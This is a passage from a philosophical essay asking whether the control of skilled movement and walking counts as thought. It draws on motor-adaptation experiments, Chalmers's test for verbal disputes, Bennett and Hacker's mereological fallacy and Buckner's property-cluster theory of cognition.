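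3. It is independent of the overall path of the movement, which a separate system plans in advance. But people who were only following a planned path wouldn't leave harmless errors uncorrected, as they do.
4. It is insensitive to meaning, so it cannot respond to what a goal is about.
5. It is independent of the person's intentions, which may trigger a movement but don't guide it afterwards.

Some of Fridland's best evidence comes from an experiment that Diedrichsen published in 2007. People reached with both hands at once, either moving each hand to its own target or moving a single cursor, which showed the average position of the two hands, to a single target. When something disturbed one hand, only that hand made a correction if the hands had separate targets, but both did if they shared a cursor. Fridland takes such results to mean that motor control responds directly to the person's goal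 throughout the movement.

Fridland's evidence rules out the idea that skilled movements are fixed routines, but Stanley and Krakauer never say that they are. She infers much of that view from their claim that acuity is not knowledge, and they could reply that acuity improves most where precision matters. A goal can also affect every correction in a movement without anything in the motor system understanding the goal. In optimal feedback control, for example, changing how much an error matters alters all the later commands, even if an engineer made the change before the movement began.

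Fridland acknowledges a gap in her account. If intentions continually guide the details of a movement, they must stay coordinated with motor representations, which have a different format, and she says nobody has yet explained how they do.

Neil Levy agrees with Fridland that fine control is intelligent, and he also connects it with knowledge. According to Shepherd, Levy thinks that motor representations don't have the structure of propositions but are still "representations in virtue of which agents possess knowledge". Suppose that after an illness a pianist can still describe every bar of a sonata and move each finger normally, but can no longer hit the right notes. Levy would presumably say that she has lost some of her knowledge, whereas Stanley and Krakauer could say that she has kept her knowledge and lost acuity. Ordinary speech doesn't settle the matter, because it is natural to say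 both that she no longer knows how to play the sonata and that she knows how but can't do it any more.

Even if Levy is right, having knowledge isn't the same as thinking. The pianist's motor representations could be part of what she knows without being part of what she thinks as she plays.

### Dreyfus and the expert who does not think

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that experts act well because they have stopped thinking about what to do. He compared the rules a beginner follows to training wheels, and saw no more reason to think an expert still follows rules unconsciously than to think a cyclist still rides with invisible training wheels. He thought a proficient player sees what she needs to achieve but has to decide how, while an expert sees both at once.

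Dreyfus based this largely on what skilled action is like for the person doing it. He wrote that "mindedness is the enemy of embodied coping", where embodied coping is absorbed activity in which people respond to a situation without stepping back from it. Like Ryle, he denied that skilled people must be consulting rules too quickly to notice. But he also denied that experts are thinking in some less obvious way, whereas Ryle said the mountaineer thinks what he is doing.

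Stanley and Krakauer object that Dreyfus's expert tennis player is too much like H.M. at his drawing. The comparison is a little unfair, since Dreyfus's expert remembers what tennis is and can respond to thousands of situations. But they are right that players also use facts they have only just learned. A player who notices that her opponent has hurt an ankle can see why drop shots would help and start playing them, even if she has never practised against an injured opponent.

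### Knowing about an error and still making it

Experiments on sensorimotor adaptation test more directly whether what people know affects how they move. Adaptation is the gradual correction of movements when something alters their sensory results. In a typical experiment, people reach for a target without seeing their hand, while watching a cursor that moves at an angle to the hand's direction.

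Pietro Mazzoni and Krakauer published the best-known of these experiments in 2006. Suppose the target is at twelve on a clock face and the computer turns the cursor's path 45 degrees anticlockwise. A hand that moves towards twelve then sends the cursor towards a point halfway between ten and eleven. After people had made a few such errors, the researchers told them about the rotation and advised them to aim at a neighbouring target 45 degrees clockwise of the real one, halfway between one and two. The cursor then went to twelve, and the error immediately fell to almost zero.

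But as people went on reaching, the error came back. The cursor drifted clockwise, away from the target they wanted to hit and towards the one they were aiming at. According to Mylopoulos, in *The Modularity of the Motor System*, people were surprised by the errors and didn't realise they were getting closer to the neighbouring target. Their nervous systems seem to have detected that the cursor was landing 45 degrees from where they aimed, and gradually adjusted the hand to reduce that difference, even though the cursor was landing where they wanted it.

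*Understanding implicit and explicit sensorimotor learning through neural dynamics* reports that the hand's direction changed by the same amount in people who had no strategy, but for them the change reduced the error. The same unconscious process helped one group and hindered the other, which suggests that it doesn't depend on whether the person is succeeding at the task.

People can overcome the drift if they have time. Mazzoni and Krakauer's participants made 80 reaches with the strategy. Taylor and Ivry (2011), in *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning*, had participants make 320, and by the end the error had almost disappeared again. In interviews afterwards, some participants said they had deliberately changed where they aimed. Their knowledge had allowed them to compensate for the unconscious adjustment but hadn't stopped it.

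In 2014, Jordan Taylor, Krakauer and Richard Ivry found a simple way to measure the two processes separately. They put numbers around the target and asked people to say before each reach which number they were aiming at. If a woman says she is aiming 30 degrees to one side of the target and her hand goes 45 degrees to that side, the remaining 15 degrees are the unconscious change. In their 2024 review, *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning*, Tsay, Kim and colleagues report that deliberate aiming explains a large part of what people learn. When people stop using any strategy and reach straight for the target after a 45-degree rotation, their hands still go to one side, but usually by only about 15 to 25 degrees.

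Deliberate aiming and unconscious adaptation also behave differently. People adjust their aim more when the rotation is larger, and can do so even if they see the result of each reach late. Unconscious adaptation is about the same size across a wide range of rotations and depends on seeing the result promptly. Older people tend to be worse at finding a strategy but adapt unconsciously at least as well as younger people. Wilterson and Taylor (2021), in *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, found that unconscious adaptation still levelled off when people trained for five days, although one might expect practice to shift correction from deliberate aiming to unconscious adaptation.

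The subtraction assumes that the two processes add up, but Tsay and colleagues cite evidence that the two may compete for the same error, so that a change in one affects the other. Asking people where they are aiming could also prompt them to look for a strategy they would not otherwise have used. The drift in the 2006 experiment doesn't depend on these reports, though, and is hard to explain without at least two processes.

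This research also gives us a better idea of what H.M. was doing. If a computer reverses left and right while someone reaches straight ahead, the cursor strays to the left when the hand strays slightly to the right. The usual automatic correction then pushes the hand further right and makes the error worse. Alkis Hadjiosif, Krakauer and Adrian Haith found this growing drift in 2021, even when people were trying to bring the cursor to the target. Tsay and colleagues report that deliberate strategy, as measured by what people say about their aim, accounts for more than 90 per cent of learning in a mirror-reversed reaching task.

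H.M. may therefore have relied heavily on conscious strategy within each session. But he couldn't have remembered a strategy from one day to the next, so something else must explain why he kept improving. His motor acuity could have improved, or he could have stored a way of drawing that he had first worked out by thinking.

### Is motor control closed to belief?

Mylopoulos argues from experiments like these that the motor system is partly closed to what a person knows. She distinguishes influencing a system from giving it access to information. A diner's order influences what a restaurant kitchen cooks, but it doesn't let the cooks check the diner's medical records for an allergy. Similarly, Mylopoulos thinks that intentions set the motor system's goals, but that the system can't draw on the person's other beliefs and intentions to work out how to achieve them. On her view, it can use only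 the information in the intention, information from the senses and its own stored information about movement. Philosophers call a system with such limited access informationally encapsulated.

One of her examples involves goggles that shift everything the wearer sees to one side. A wearer who throws balls at a target misses at first, then gradually adapts. After taking the goggles off, the thrower misses on the other side for several throws. The thrower knows the goggles are off and where the target is, and can take as long as they like over each throw, but this doesn't immediately correct their aim.

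In a different experiment, Laure Pisella and colleagues asked people to point at a target and to stop if it jumped. Some people's hands followed the target anyway, to their great frustration. Mylopoulos doesn't count this as evidence for her view, because it happened only in movements that lasted less than 300 milliseconds, so the intention to stop may have come too late.

Her view also fits much of Fridland's evidence. The hands in Diedrichsen's experiment could respond to the person's goal because the goal reached the motor system through an intention. Taylor and Ivry's participants overcame the drift by changing what they intended, not by switching off the adaptation. Shepherd describes later work by Day and colleagues suggesting that adaptation is strongest near where people mean to reach, so an intention can affect even what they learn unconsciously.

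Still, Mylopoulos draws a conclusion about the whole motor system from experiments on one of its processes. Unconscious adaptation keeps movements accurate as the body and its surroundings change, and it may be unusually resistant to knowledge because it has to work whatever the person believes. The processes that select a grip or a foothold could be more open to knowledge. To test this, researchers would need to change what people believe without changing what they intend or attend to, which is difficult because people usually change their intentions when they learn something relevant.

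Even a completely encapsulated system could be part of the mind. Two lines of equal length can look unequal to someone who has just measured them, and we still count seeing as mental. But when a person reasons about which way to walk home, anything she knows might be relevant. If Mylopoulos is right, the process that determines how her legs move can't draw on her knowledge so freely, which makes it less like reasoning.

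### Deliberation that practice has stored

In *The intelligent reflex*, Krakauer proposes another way for knowledge to get into movement. When people start to learn a skill, they think through what to do. With practice, they store the results as control policies, which they can retrieve quickly without repeating the thinking. Krakauer describes habits and reflexes acquired this way as having past intelligence "baked into them". The proposal doesn't lead to Ryle's regress, because retrieving a stored policy doesn't require anyone to consider a rule.

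Krakauer gives the example of a bank card's PIN. At first people say the four numbers to themselves as they type, but eventually they can type them without thinking of the numbers. Krakauer can still type one PIN that he can no longer recite. He thinks something similar happened to H.M., who started with instructions and then practised until he could draw automatically while looking in a mirror. This differs from what he and Stanley wrote in 2013, that the part H.M. retained was not knowledge at all.

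Long-latency reflexes, like the one that steadies a cup, can change as people learn a new task, which gives the proposal some support. Krakauer also mentions studies in which intelligence tests predicted how well young players did at chess, but not how masters ranked against one another. We would expect this if stored patterns gradually replace reasoning. But masters may also differ less in intelligence than beginners do, which would weaken the correlation even if masters reasoned a great deal.

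Tsay and colleagues place storage within a broader framework of three processes. Reasoning is working out how actions lead to results, refinement is adjusting a movement to make it more accurate or efficient, and retrieval is recognising a situation and recalling a suitable control policy. For example, a new cyclist works out that pushing one handlebar turns the bicycle, refines the timing and force of her turns, and years later retrieves the right response when she rides onto sand. The framework is mainly a proposal for future research, since most of the experiments behind it lasted minutes and involved much simpler tasks than cycling.

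Even if Krakauer is right about typing a PIN, it isn't obvious that someone who types it automatically is thinking. A railway timetable contains the results of much thought, but it doesn't think. A person who has stored the results of her own thinking is different, because she can sometimes reconsider them. If she remembers that seven eights are fifty-six, she can use this to work out the price of seven tickets, or check it by adding. She can still reason with what she remembers, even though she is no longer doing the multiplication.

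Krakauer's forgotten PIN isn't available in this way. When he first learned it, he could have said whether its digits add up to more than twenty, but now he presumably couldn't without typing it or imagining typing it. By Stich's test, a belief has become a subdoxastic state. His fingers go to the right keys because he once thought about the PIN, but that doesn't make the present typing a thought.

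If "thought" means any information processing that guides flexible behaviour, retrieving a policy could count as thought, as long as the person retrieves different policies in different situations. But under this definition, it doesn't matter whether the person ever deliberated. An evolved response would also be thought if it were equally flexible.

This matters for walking, because toddlers don't learn to walk by working through instructions on how to shift their weight. The philosopher Daniel Burnston also objects more generally to the idea of baked-in knowledge. *Skilled Action Control* (Mylopoulos and Pacherie, 2021) explains that he thinks the representations that guide skilled movement don't have definite enough contents to contain propositions. Even if that objection fails, people who never deliberated about how to walk can't have stored that deliberation.

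Krakauer accepts that some flexible responses, such as a kitten's hunting when it first sees a bird, have always been automatic, but says his argument concerns practice. Tsay and colleagues apply their framework to walking, but cautiously. They say that the progression from sitting to walking is partly innate, that most of what children learn about walking probably comes from unconscious refinement, and that children are unlikely to reason about it in complex ways. They suggest that a child might use simpler rules of thumb, such as repeating what worked and avoiding what didn't, but admit that it is debatable whether this is reasoning. "Reasoning" seems too strong a word for this kind of learning, since even rats with cut spinal cords learned from the results of their movements.

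The proposal fits additions to walking better than walking itself. A mountaineer may learn from a guide to place all the points of his crampons flat on the ice, think about it for a few days, and then do it without thinking. His steps on the ice would then contain some stored advice, but the alternation of his legs and most of the control that keeps him upright would not. Ian Waterman did have to work out how to walk by thinking, but even with practice he still has to think about it, so storing what he learned may also depend on the sensory signals he lacks.

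### What experts attend to

Dreyfus's view seems to predict that experts will do worse if they think about their movements. Sian Beilock and colleagues tested this with golf. According to Bermúdez's *Do we reflect while performing skillful actions?*, they found in 2004 that experienced golfers putted more accurately when distracted from their movements than when told to focus on them. Novices showed the opposite pattern.

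In an earlier experiment, Beilock and colleagues asked golfers to list the steps in a typical putt, and then the steps they had taken in their last one. Experienced golfers gave longer descriptions of a typical putt than novices did, but the shortest descriptions of their last putt. They evidently knew a lot of facts about putting but had either paid little attention to the steps they took or quickly forgotten them.

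The philosopher Barbara Montero replies that these golfers weren't experts. In the experiment on recall, they were high-school and college students with at least two years of competitive golf, or players with a handicap below eight. Montero reserves "expert" for people who have practised thoughtfully almost every day for about ten years and still do. Such people are used to examining their own technique, so attending to it might not harm their performance. This is a fair objection to applying the results to professionals, but it doesn't show that they would have done better.

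What people attend to also matters. Bermúdez argues that golfers and other athletes do badly when they try to control the separate parts of a movement, but also when worries distract them from the movement as a whole. A golfer can therefore concentrate on sending the ball to the hole without thinking about her wrists. The experiments with novices and students are evidence against thinking about the wrists, but they don't show that good putting is thoughtless.

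In *Applying Intelligence to the Reflexes*, Sutton, McIlwain, Christensen et al. (2011) argue that experts think while they act. They accept that experts rarely stop to deliberate, but hold that "thinking on one's feet is still a form of thinking". A top cricketer has less than half a second to hit a ball travelling at 140 kilometres an hour, yet his stroke can reflect what he knows about the bowler, the state of the match and where the fielders are standing. Sutton and his colleagues hold that this takes more than a well-drilled reflex.

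Papineau would say that the batsman did the thinking before the bowler released the ball, when he looked at the fielders and decided what kind of stroke to play, and that this decision then affected the stroke without further thought. It would be hard to choose between these accounts by watching the batsman play. It might help to give him relevant information, such as a fielder's change of position, at different moments before the ball arrives and see how late it can come and still alter the stroke. Even then, a very late change in the stroke could be a fast correction like the ones in reaching experiments, unless it depended on something the batsman had to understand about the match.

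Sutton and colleagues extend their view to everyday habits such as brushing one's teeth, which they say can still adapt to the day's circumstances. A man walking to the station may slow down because he knows the friend beside him is tired. But we can explain this by his decision to keep her company, without supposing that he thinks about each step. Montero's reply to Beilock doesn't help to show that he does, because it concerns experts who have spent ten years trying to improve, and hardly anyone works at ordinary walking that way. In that respect, walkers are more like the student golfers, though a ballet dancer crossing a stage may be an exception.

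## Is the answer settled by definition or by neuroscience?

Two people can agree about every experiment on walking and still disagree about whether walking is thinking. William James described a similar argument in 1907, about whether a man who walks round a tree also goes round a squirrel that keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. James answered that it depends on what "going round" means. The man goes round the squirrel if that means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means getting behind it at some point. Once people distinguish these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

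The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. He suggests a test for people who aren't sure whether their own dispute is verbal:

1. They stop using the word, along with any close synonyms.
2. They try to state at least part of their disagreement in other words.
3. If they can, and the new disagreement isn't verbal too, they were arguing about more than a word. If they can't, they were probably arguing only about the word.

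For example, people who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer can drop the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he stabbed the victim. Astronomers who argued about whether Pluto is a planet would have had much less to disagree about without the word "planet".

### The pavement walker without the word "thought"

Suppose Anna and Ben watch a man walk while he talks on the phone. Anna says the control of his steps is a kind of thinking, and Ben says it isn't. Now suppose they have to continue the discussion without the words "thought" and "thinking", or "intelligent" and "mental", which could start the same argument again.

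They turn out to agree about a great deal. The man pays little attention to his legs and can't say which muscles tightened. His steps suit the ground, and the states that set the bend of his knee play no part in his opinions about anything else. But Anna and Ben may still disagree about several things:

- whether he experiences any of the signals that guide his feet
- whether his knowledge can affect the details of a step without changing what he intends to do
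- whether anything in his nervous system represents the cost of a movement
- whether his steps would improve on unfamiliar ground while his attention stayed on the call
- whether the mechanisms that control his steps are also at work when he deliberates

None of these is a disagreement about the word "thought", so a dispute about walking doesn't have to be verbal. But Chalmers adds that a remaining disagreement is part of the original dispute only if settling it, either way, would lead both people to the same answer to the original question. Suppose researchers establish that the nervous system does represent costs. If Ben uses "thought" only for conscious episodes, he can still say that the man isn't thinking about his steps. He and Anna really did disagree about costs, but that wasn't why they disagreed about walking.

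Chalmers also suggests giving each meaning its own word. "C-thinking" could mean having a conscious episode, and "F-thinking" could mean processing information in a way that guides flexible behaviour. Anna and Ben may both accept that controlling the man's steps involves F-thinking but no C-thinking. If they then have nothing left to disagree about, their dispute was verbal. Fridland and Mylopoulos, by contrast, disagree about how far a person's knowledge and intentions influence motor control. They would still disagree whichever words we removed, so their dispute is not verbal.

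Anna might object that they still disagree about which of the two is really thinking. Chalmers considers this kind of reply and finds it hard to see what could depend on the answer besides facts about how people use the word. If two people agree about a vehicle's engine, wheels and purpose but not about whether it is a car, they have no further fact about the vehicle to discover.

Chalmers makes an exception for a few very basic words, and "conscious" may be one of them. If Anna and Ben disagree about whether the man faintly experiences the signals from his legs, they can say "experience" instead of "conscious", but they may find no simpler way to put the question. Chalmers thinks they would still be disagreeing about a fact. Dennett thinks that once we know what a creature can discriminate, report and so on, there is nothing more to ask about its consciousness. So people who define thought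 as a conscious episode may still have a factual dispute about walking that experiments are poorly suited to settle.

Cohnitz (2020) points out in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that if a dispute is merely verbal, it seems we should declare it over. Some philosophers would refuse to do this with a dispute about "thought", because they regard one way of using the word as a mistake rather than an alternative.

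### Why no experiment could show that a brain thinks

In their 2003 book *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argued that it makes no sense to say that a brain thinks. Bennett and Hacker (2006), in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, defended the argument against two of its critics. It runs roughly as follows:

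1. A sentence has to make sense before it can be true or false.
2. It makes sense to say that something thinks only if it makes sense to describe it as behaving thoughtfully.
3. People behave thoughtfully, but a brain doesn't behave at all. It can't look under a sofa for the cat, or look puzzled when the cat isn't there.
4. So "the brain thinks" is neither true nor false, and no experiment could show that it is true.

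They call the mistake the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. It is like saying that an aeroplane's engines fly, when only the whole aeroplane does. In their view, someone who wants to see thinking should watch a surgeon operate or a chess player play, not look at their brains. Neuroscientists can find out which parts of the brain a person needs in order to think, but a woman who decides at a bus stop to go home by the park makes that decision at the bus stop, not in her brain.

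Bennett and Hacker accept that some words for what people feel also apply to parts of their bodies, since a leg can hurt. They also accept that a person can think without showing it, but they claim that she must be the kind of being that could show it. They deny that even a computer literally calculates, because it doesn't grasp concepts, so they would reject the broadest use of "thought" for machines as well as brains.

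If they are right, nobody could show that the motor system thinks by recording its activity, however well it corrected a stumble. But the man on the phone is a whole human being who can behave thoughtfully, so it makes sense to ask whether he is thinking about his steps. To answer, we would have to look at what he does, as Ryle did with the mountaineer. The argument is therefore much more useful against the claim that the walker's nervous system thinks than against the claim that the walker does.

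### Dennett, Searle and Figdor

Dennett defends extending words like "believe" to parts of the brain. In an example that Bennett and Hacker report, he says that a young child can "sort of believe" that her father is a doctor, and that part of a brain can similarly sort of believe that there is an open door ahead. Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, explains that Dennett attributes increasingly simple psychological abilities to the brain to explain behaviour, much as Fodor's little man gave simpler jobs to his workers.

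Bennett and Hacker answer that the child does some of the things that show belief. If someone asks where the doctor is, she points to her father's office. No part of a brain can point or answer a question. They add that a brain is no more like a believer than it is like an ocean, which is also grey and wrinkled and has currents running through it.

The joke is unfair to the science of movement. Bennett and Hacker accept that an analogy can be fruitful, as when comparing electricity to flowing water led scientists to a testable, mathematical theory. They say that Dennett's approach has produced nothing similar. But researchers who describe the nervous system as estimating the state of the body and weighing costs have produced such theories, which predict, for example, which errors people will leave uncorrected. So the terms "estimate" and "cost" seem justified by Bennett and Hacker's own standard.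 Still, the success of these theories doesn't show that a nervous system thinks when it estimates, just as the success of the water analogy didn't show that electricity is a liquid.

Searle objected that the brain is part of a person's body, not part of the person, so it is wrong to speak of a confusion between part and whole. Bennett and Hacker reply that the brain is certainly part of the human being. *Behind the Mereological Fallacy* (2012) shares Searle's doubt that brains are parts of persons, but it reformulates Bennett and Hacker's argument rather than abandoning it. Searle also accused Bennett and Hacker of confusing thought and pain with the behaviour that is only evidence of them. They deny this, and *Do Brains Think?* concludes that the accusation of behaviourism fails.

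Searle thinks that mental events happen in the brain, as digestion happens in the stomach. Bennett and Hacker answer that we can open a stomach and see food digesting, but we can't open a skull and see thinking. This isn't a strong reply, because plenty of things happen where nobody can see them. But locating thought in the brain doesn't make motor control a kind of thought, and Searle's connection principle would still exclude motor control.

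The philosopher Carrie Figdor goes further than Dennett. She defends Literalism, the view that a word such as "decide" can apply to neurons in the same sense as to people. In *The Nonsense View*, a chapter of her 2018 book, she argues that Bennett and Hacker's criticism fails by their own standards and that neuroscientists who know about it don't accept it. Bennett and Hacker say they are describing how competent speakers use psychological words, but neuroscientists are competent speakers, and they still say that neurons decide and predict.

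Bennett and Hacker could answer that a whole profession can be confused. They think this has happened with the "neural code", because a code requires people who have agreed on its conventions. Part of Figdor's case is that scientists use the same mathematical models for people and for much simpler systems. But a shared model can't be enough to show that a system thinks, because the same equation describes a ring held between two springs and a person weighing two pieces of evidence. If Figdor is right, the claim that part of the motor system thinks could be literally true, but someone would still have to show that it is.

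### Whales, fish and the case for discovery

Bennett and Hacker's argument depends on a sharp distinction between truths about meaning and truths about the world. The philosopher W. V. Quine rejected this distinction, and according to *Do Brains Think?*, his followers raise the most powerful objection to Bennett and Hacker's strict separation of psychology from neurology. Bennett and Hacker reply that nobody needs zoology to confirm that vixens are female.

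Whales are a harder case for the view that definition settles the answer. People used to call whales fish, biologists decided that whales were mammals, and most of us now say that the old usage was wrong. Scientists seem to have discovered what the word "fish" covers. Perhaps neuroscientists could likewise discover that "thought" covers the control of stepping.

Chalmers doubts that the dispute about whales was so simple. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael insists that the whale is a fish, then lists its lungs and warm blood as differences from other fish. He knows the relevant anatomy, so he needn't disagree with the biologist Linnaeus about any fact. Biologists could add that whales share many features with cows and bats, including how they feed their young, and that common descent explains why these features go together. If we know that an unfamiliar animal is a mammal, we can predict far more about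 it than if we know only that it swims. That gave people a good reason to use the word "fish" as biologists do, but they still had to choose to use it that way.

Researchers could correct our use of "thought" in the same way only if they found that deliberation and the control of stepping share something that explains many of their other features. The rest of us would then also have to care more about this similarity than about the differences.

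### Buckner's cluster

Cameron Buckner's *A Property Cluster Theory of Cognition* (2015) explains what such a discovery would involve. The theory is about cognition, which may include more than thought. Buckner derives eight kinds of flexibility from the tests psychologists use to decide whether an animal's behaviour is cognitive. Buckner applies the theory to animal learning rather than walking, but we can roughly compare the control of stepping with the behaviour of the animals that passed the tests.

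| Kind of flexibility | An animal example | The control of stepping |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to context | On hearing an eagle alarm, a vervet monkey leaves a treetop but hides deeper in a bush. | Yes. The same touch on a cat's paw makes the leg bend or straighten, depending on what the leg is doing. |
| Learning new tasks quickly | Monkeys that had solved many similar puzzles needed only one try to see how the next one worked. | Little sign of it. Unconscious adaptation is mostly gradual. |
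| Sorting things into classes | Pigeons trained on many triangles treated triangles and other shapes as sharply different. | No sign of it. |
| Learning abstract relations | Pigeons could tell whether a set of unfamiliar icons were all the same. | No sign of it. |
| Combining the senses | Horses looked longer when they saw one familiar horse walk away and then heard another. | Yes. Balance depends on the eyes, inner ear, muscles and joints. |
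| Dropping a response when circumstances change | Animals learn to choose the option that used to be wrong. | Partly. A walker can stop at will, but people who adapt to distorting goggles still miss their target after taking them off. |
| Ordering things along a scale | Animals that learn to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E also choose B over D. | No sign of it, although stepping depends on graded quantities such as height. |
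| Forming expectations | Rooks looked longer at pictures of objects resting on nothing. | Partly. The nervous system predicts the results of its own commands. |

In Buckner's account, a process doesn't need all eight kinds to be cognitive, but one or two aren't enough. Animals can learn very quickly to avoid a food that made them sick, but Buckner doesn't count this as cognition because it links only tastes with nausea. The control of stepping and the isolated spinal cord are also flexible about only a narrow range of things. Grau and colleagues say that some of the cord's achievements are comparable to what psychologists accept as evidence of cognition in tasks that involve the brain, but those achievements concern only a few responses.

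Buckner also requires the eight kinds to occur together because of a shared mechanism, as the properties of metals do. Metals tend to be shiny, easy to shape and good at conducting heat and electricity, and they have these properties together because of how their outer electrons behave. Mercury is unusual because it is liquid at room temperature, but the behavior of its outer electrons still explains why it is a metal.

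One candidate for the mechanism shared by all cognition is a group of structures in the temporal lobes that includes the hippocampus and records relations between stimuli. H.M. still got better at tracing a star in a mirror after surgeons removed much of this region, so if this proposal is right, much motor learning isn't cognitive. The other candidate is a pattern of connections that many networks across the brain might share, perhaps with more hubs linking distant regions. The size of the hippocampus predicts only 11.5 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability, which is one reason to look more widely.

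To group motor control with deliberation, researchers would have to find a mechanism that is important to both. For example, they might discover that the circuits that predict how the next footfall will feel also help a person work out what she would do if a bridge were closed. Damage to those circuits would have to impair both abilities in similar ways, and their structure would have to explain why both are flexible.

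Not every mechanism shared by motor control and thought would show that they are the same kind of process. Grau and colleagues report that learning in the spinal cord depends on changes in nerve connections that involve a molecule called the NMDA receptor, much as some learning in the brain does. But things of different kinds can share a component, as gold and sulphur both contain electrons though only gold is a metal. Whether two circuits count as alike also depends on how they are described, because any two differ in fine detail and all are alike in very general terms. Buckner accepts that the right level of detail is hard to find. If several levels were useful for different purposes, we couldn't choose between them using neuroscience alone.

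Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, argues that a shared mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient for a natural kind, and that what matters is whether the properties reliably occur together. On that view, motor control and deliberation would belong together if people who lost one usually lost the other. The cases of H.M., who kept his motor learning, and Ian Waterman, who kept his ability to plan, suggest that they don't. But these are only two people, and Waterman's illness damaged nerves outside his brain, so his case is weak evidence about how the brain is organised.

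Buckner's account also suggests that calling motor control a simple mechanism is a weak argument against counting it as thought. Psychologists once took an animal's choice of B over D as good evidence of reasoning, because the animal had been rewarded equally often for both. Then Frank and colleagues built a model that makes the same choice from learned associations, without applying any rule. Buckner replies that we should ask what else such a mechanism could do. The model's structure is based on the hippocampus and surrounding regions, so an animal that worked like the model would probably pass several of the other tests too. We should ask the same about the mechanism that controls a walker's knee, which, as far as anyone has shown, can do very little except help move his body.

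### What Krakauer's science solves

Krakauer wrote of long-latency reflexes that "the science solves the philosophical debate surprisingly easily". One of his conclusions is that these reflexes are intelligent, and the argument for it is short:

1. Actions that are flexible and directed at a goal are intelligent.
2. Long-latency reflexes are flexible and directed at a goal.
3. So long-latency reflexes are intelligent.

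The claim that the reflexes are flexible and goal-directed is empirical. If people's arms had responded the same way whether they were holding a table or a cup of tea, Marsden and his colleagues would have had evidence against it. But no experiment supports the claim that flexible, goal-directed actions are intelligent. That is how Krakauer defines "intelligence" in the article. Someone who thinks a person must have a reason for an action for it to be intelligent can accept all the recordings and still reject the conclusion that the reflexes are intelligent.

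Krakauer's broader concern is the debate about whether skill depends on knowledge of facts. He thinks the apparent conflict disappears if we ask whether each part of a skill is deliberate now, used to be deliberate, or has always been automatic. For instance, a person may deliberate about whether to swallow a pill, but the swallowing then happens automatically. This approach is close to Chalmers's method because it replaces a disputed word with descriptions that both sides can accept.

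The method clears up much of the debate, but not all of it. Krakauer says that the debate began before scientists had shown that people can make almost any deliberate procedure automatic. Yet Ryle had already described a boy who learns the rules of chess and then plays without thinking of them. Ryle and his critics could agree that this happens and still disagree about what the boy's skill consists of. Evidence that practice stores the results of deliberation shows where a skill came from, but not whether the boy's skill is now knowledge of facts.

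Krakauer is stricter about psychological words in a recent interview, Rutt's *EP 339 John Krakauer on Why Neuroscience Needs Behavior*. He objects when scientists take the psychological terms they use for an animal's behaviour and apply them to its neurons. The motor cortex helps produce movement, he says, but nobody says it moves. He thinks "representation" causes the most confusion, because scientists use it for both minds and neurons. He also criticises what he calls filler verbs. A scientist who finds that a neuron fires when a monkey reaches may write that the neuron "underlies" reaching, which sounds like an explanation but reports only a correlation.

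In the same interview, Krakauer endorses the mereological fallacy. This is consistent with calling a reflex intelligent if we take him to mean that a person's response can suit her purpose, not that part of her nervous system is clever. On that reading, his work does not support the claim that the motor cortex thinks.

Krakauer's own example of Parkinson's disease shows how a finding can be sound even when the psychological word for it is doubtful. He, Pietro Mazzoni and Anna Hristova concluded that people with the disease move slowly because they want to, which would be an odd thing to tell a patient who complains of being slow. But we can keep the result without the word "want". According to Krakauer, these patients didn't need to move slowly to be accurate, so their slowness seems to come from whatever sets the pace of a movement rather than from a fault in controlling it.

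Krakauer also contrasts the knee-jerk reflex, which anyone can understand from a diagram of a few neurons, with a person's understanding of the word "justice", which he doubts any such diagram could explain. Physiologists can draw part of the circuit for stepping, but that doesn't show that stepping isn't thought, because we would still call understanding "justice" thought if someone drew the circuit for it.

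### Negotiating how to use the word

People sometimes keep arguing even when they know they agree about the facts. In 2013, the philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell proposed that many such arguments are negotiations about how to use a word. Two sports fans may know everything about a champion racehorse and still argue about whether it is an athlete. They use the word differently, but they also have a real disagreement about whether horses deserve a place among the great athletes.

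Chalmers accepts that such questions can matter. He thinks the argument about Pluto was really about whether it would be better for "planet" to include Pluto, given how the word is used in science and in ordinary life. Even Bennett and Hacker say at one point that we could adopt a convention of calling a person's brain conscious whenever the person is, though they see nothing to recommend it. Their objection here is that the new use would not help, whereas elsewhere they object that the words make no sense.

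One reason for extending "thought" to movement is to give skilled people the credit they deserve. Krakauer mentions a 2013 article in *Time* that called the basketball player LeBron James a genius and presented this as a description readers would find odd. People who call fine motor control thinking may be objecting to the view of athletes as muscular but not clever. The objection seems justified, but we can admire James's skill without calling every part of it thought. The objection also gives us no reason to extend the word to ordinary walking, since nobody thinks the man on the phone deserves more credit for reaching the station.

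Whether the man is responsible for his steps does not depend on whether we call the process that controls them thought. If he walked into a child and knocked her over, he might say that his legs were on automatic, but we would still blame him, because he could have looked where he was going. If he had tripped on a loose slab that nobody could have noticed, we would excuse him. In both cases we are judging whether he took care, which is also what matters in Ryle's use of "thought". The broadest use would make this harder to express, because a careful walker and a careless one would both be thinking about their steps.

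Scientific usefulness, which on Klein's account ended the dispute about headless frogs, is harder to judge in advance. Grau and colleagues give a more recent example of how assumptions can affect research. The belief that the spinal cord was fixed and could do little by itself left little hope for people whose injuries had cut it off from the brain, while evidence that it can organise stepping and learn gave researchers a reason to look for treatments. This evidence helped by identifying particular abilities that researchers could test, and calling those abilities thought would not have suggested a better treatment. Using "thought" broadly might encourage scientists to look for mechanisms that stepping and deliberation share, but they can look for these without changing how they use the word.

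*Chalmers's Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control* raises a problem for anyone who hopes to settle such questions by agreeing on a definition. It argues that Chalmers assumes we control what our words mean, and that he has no account of when people who use a word differently are still talking about the same topic. A scientist can define "thought" at the start of an article, but readers will probably still take the word in its ordinary sense. If she widens its meaning until it covers the control of stepping, she may no longer be answering the question that puzzled them.

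### What would change the verdict on walking

Once people have chosen a meaning of "thought", they can say what evidence would change their minds. The table lists such evidence for the control of the phoning man's steps. If the question were whether his nervous system thinks, Bennett and Hacker would say for every row that no evidence could change their minds.

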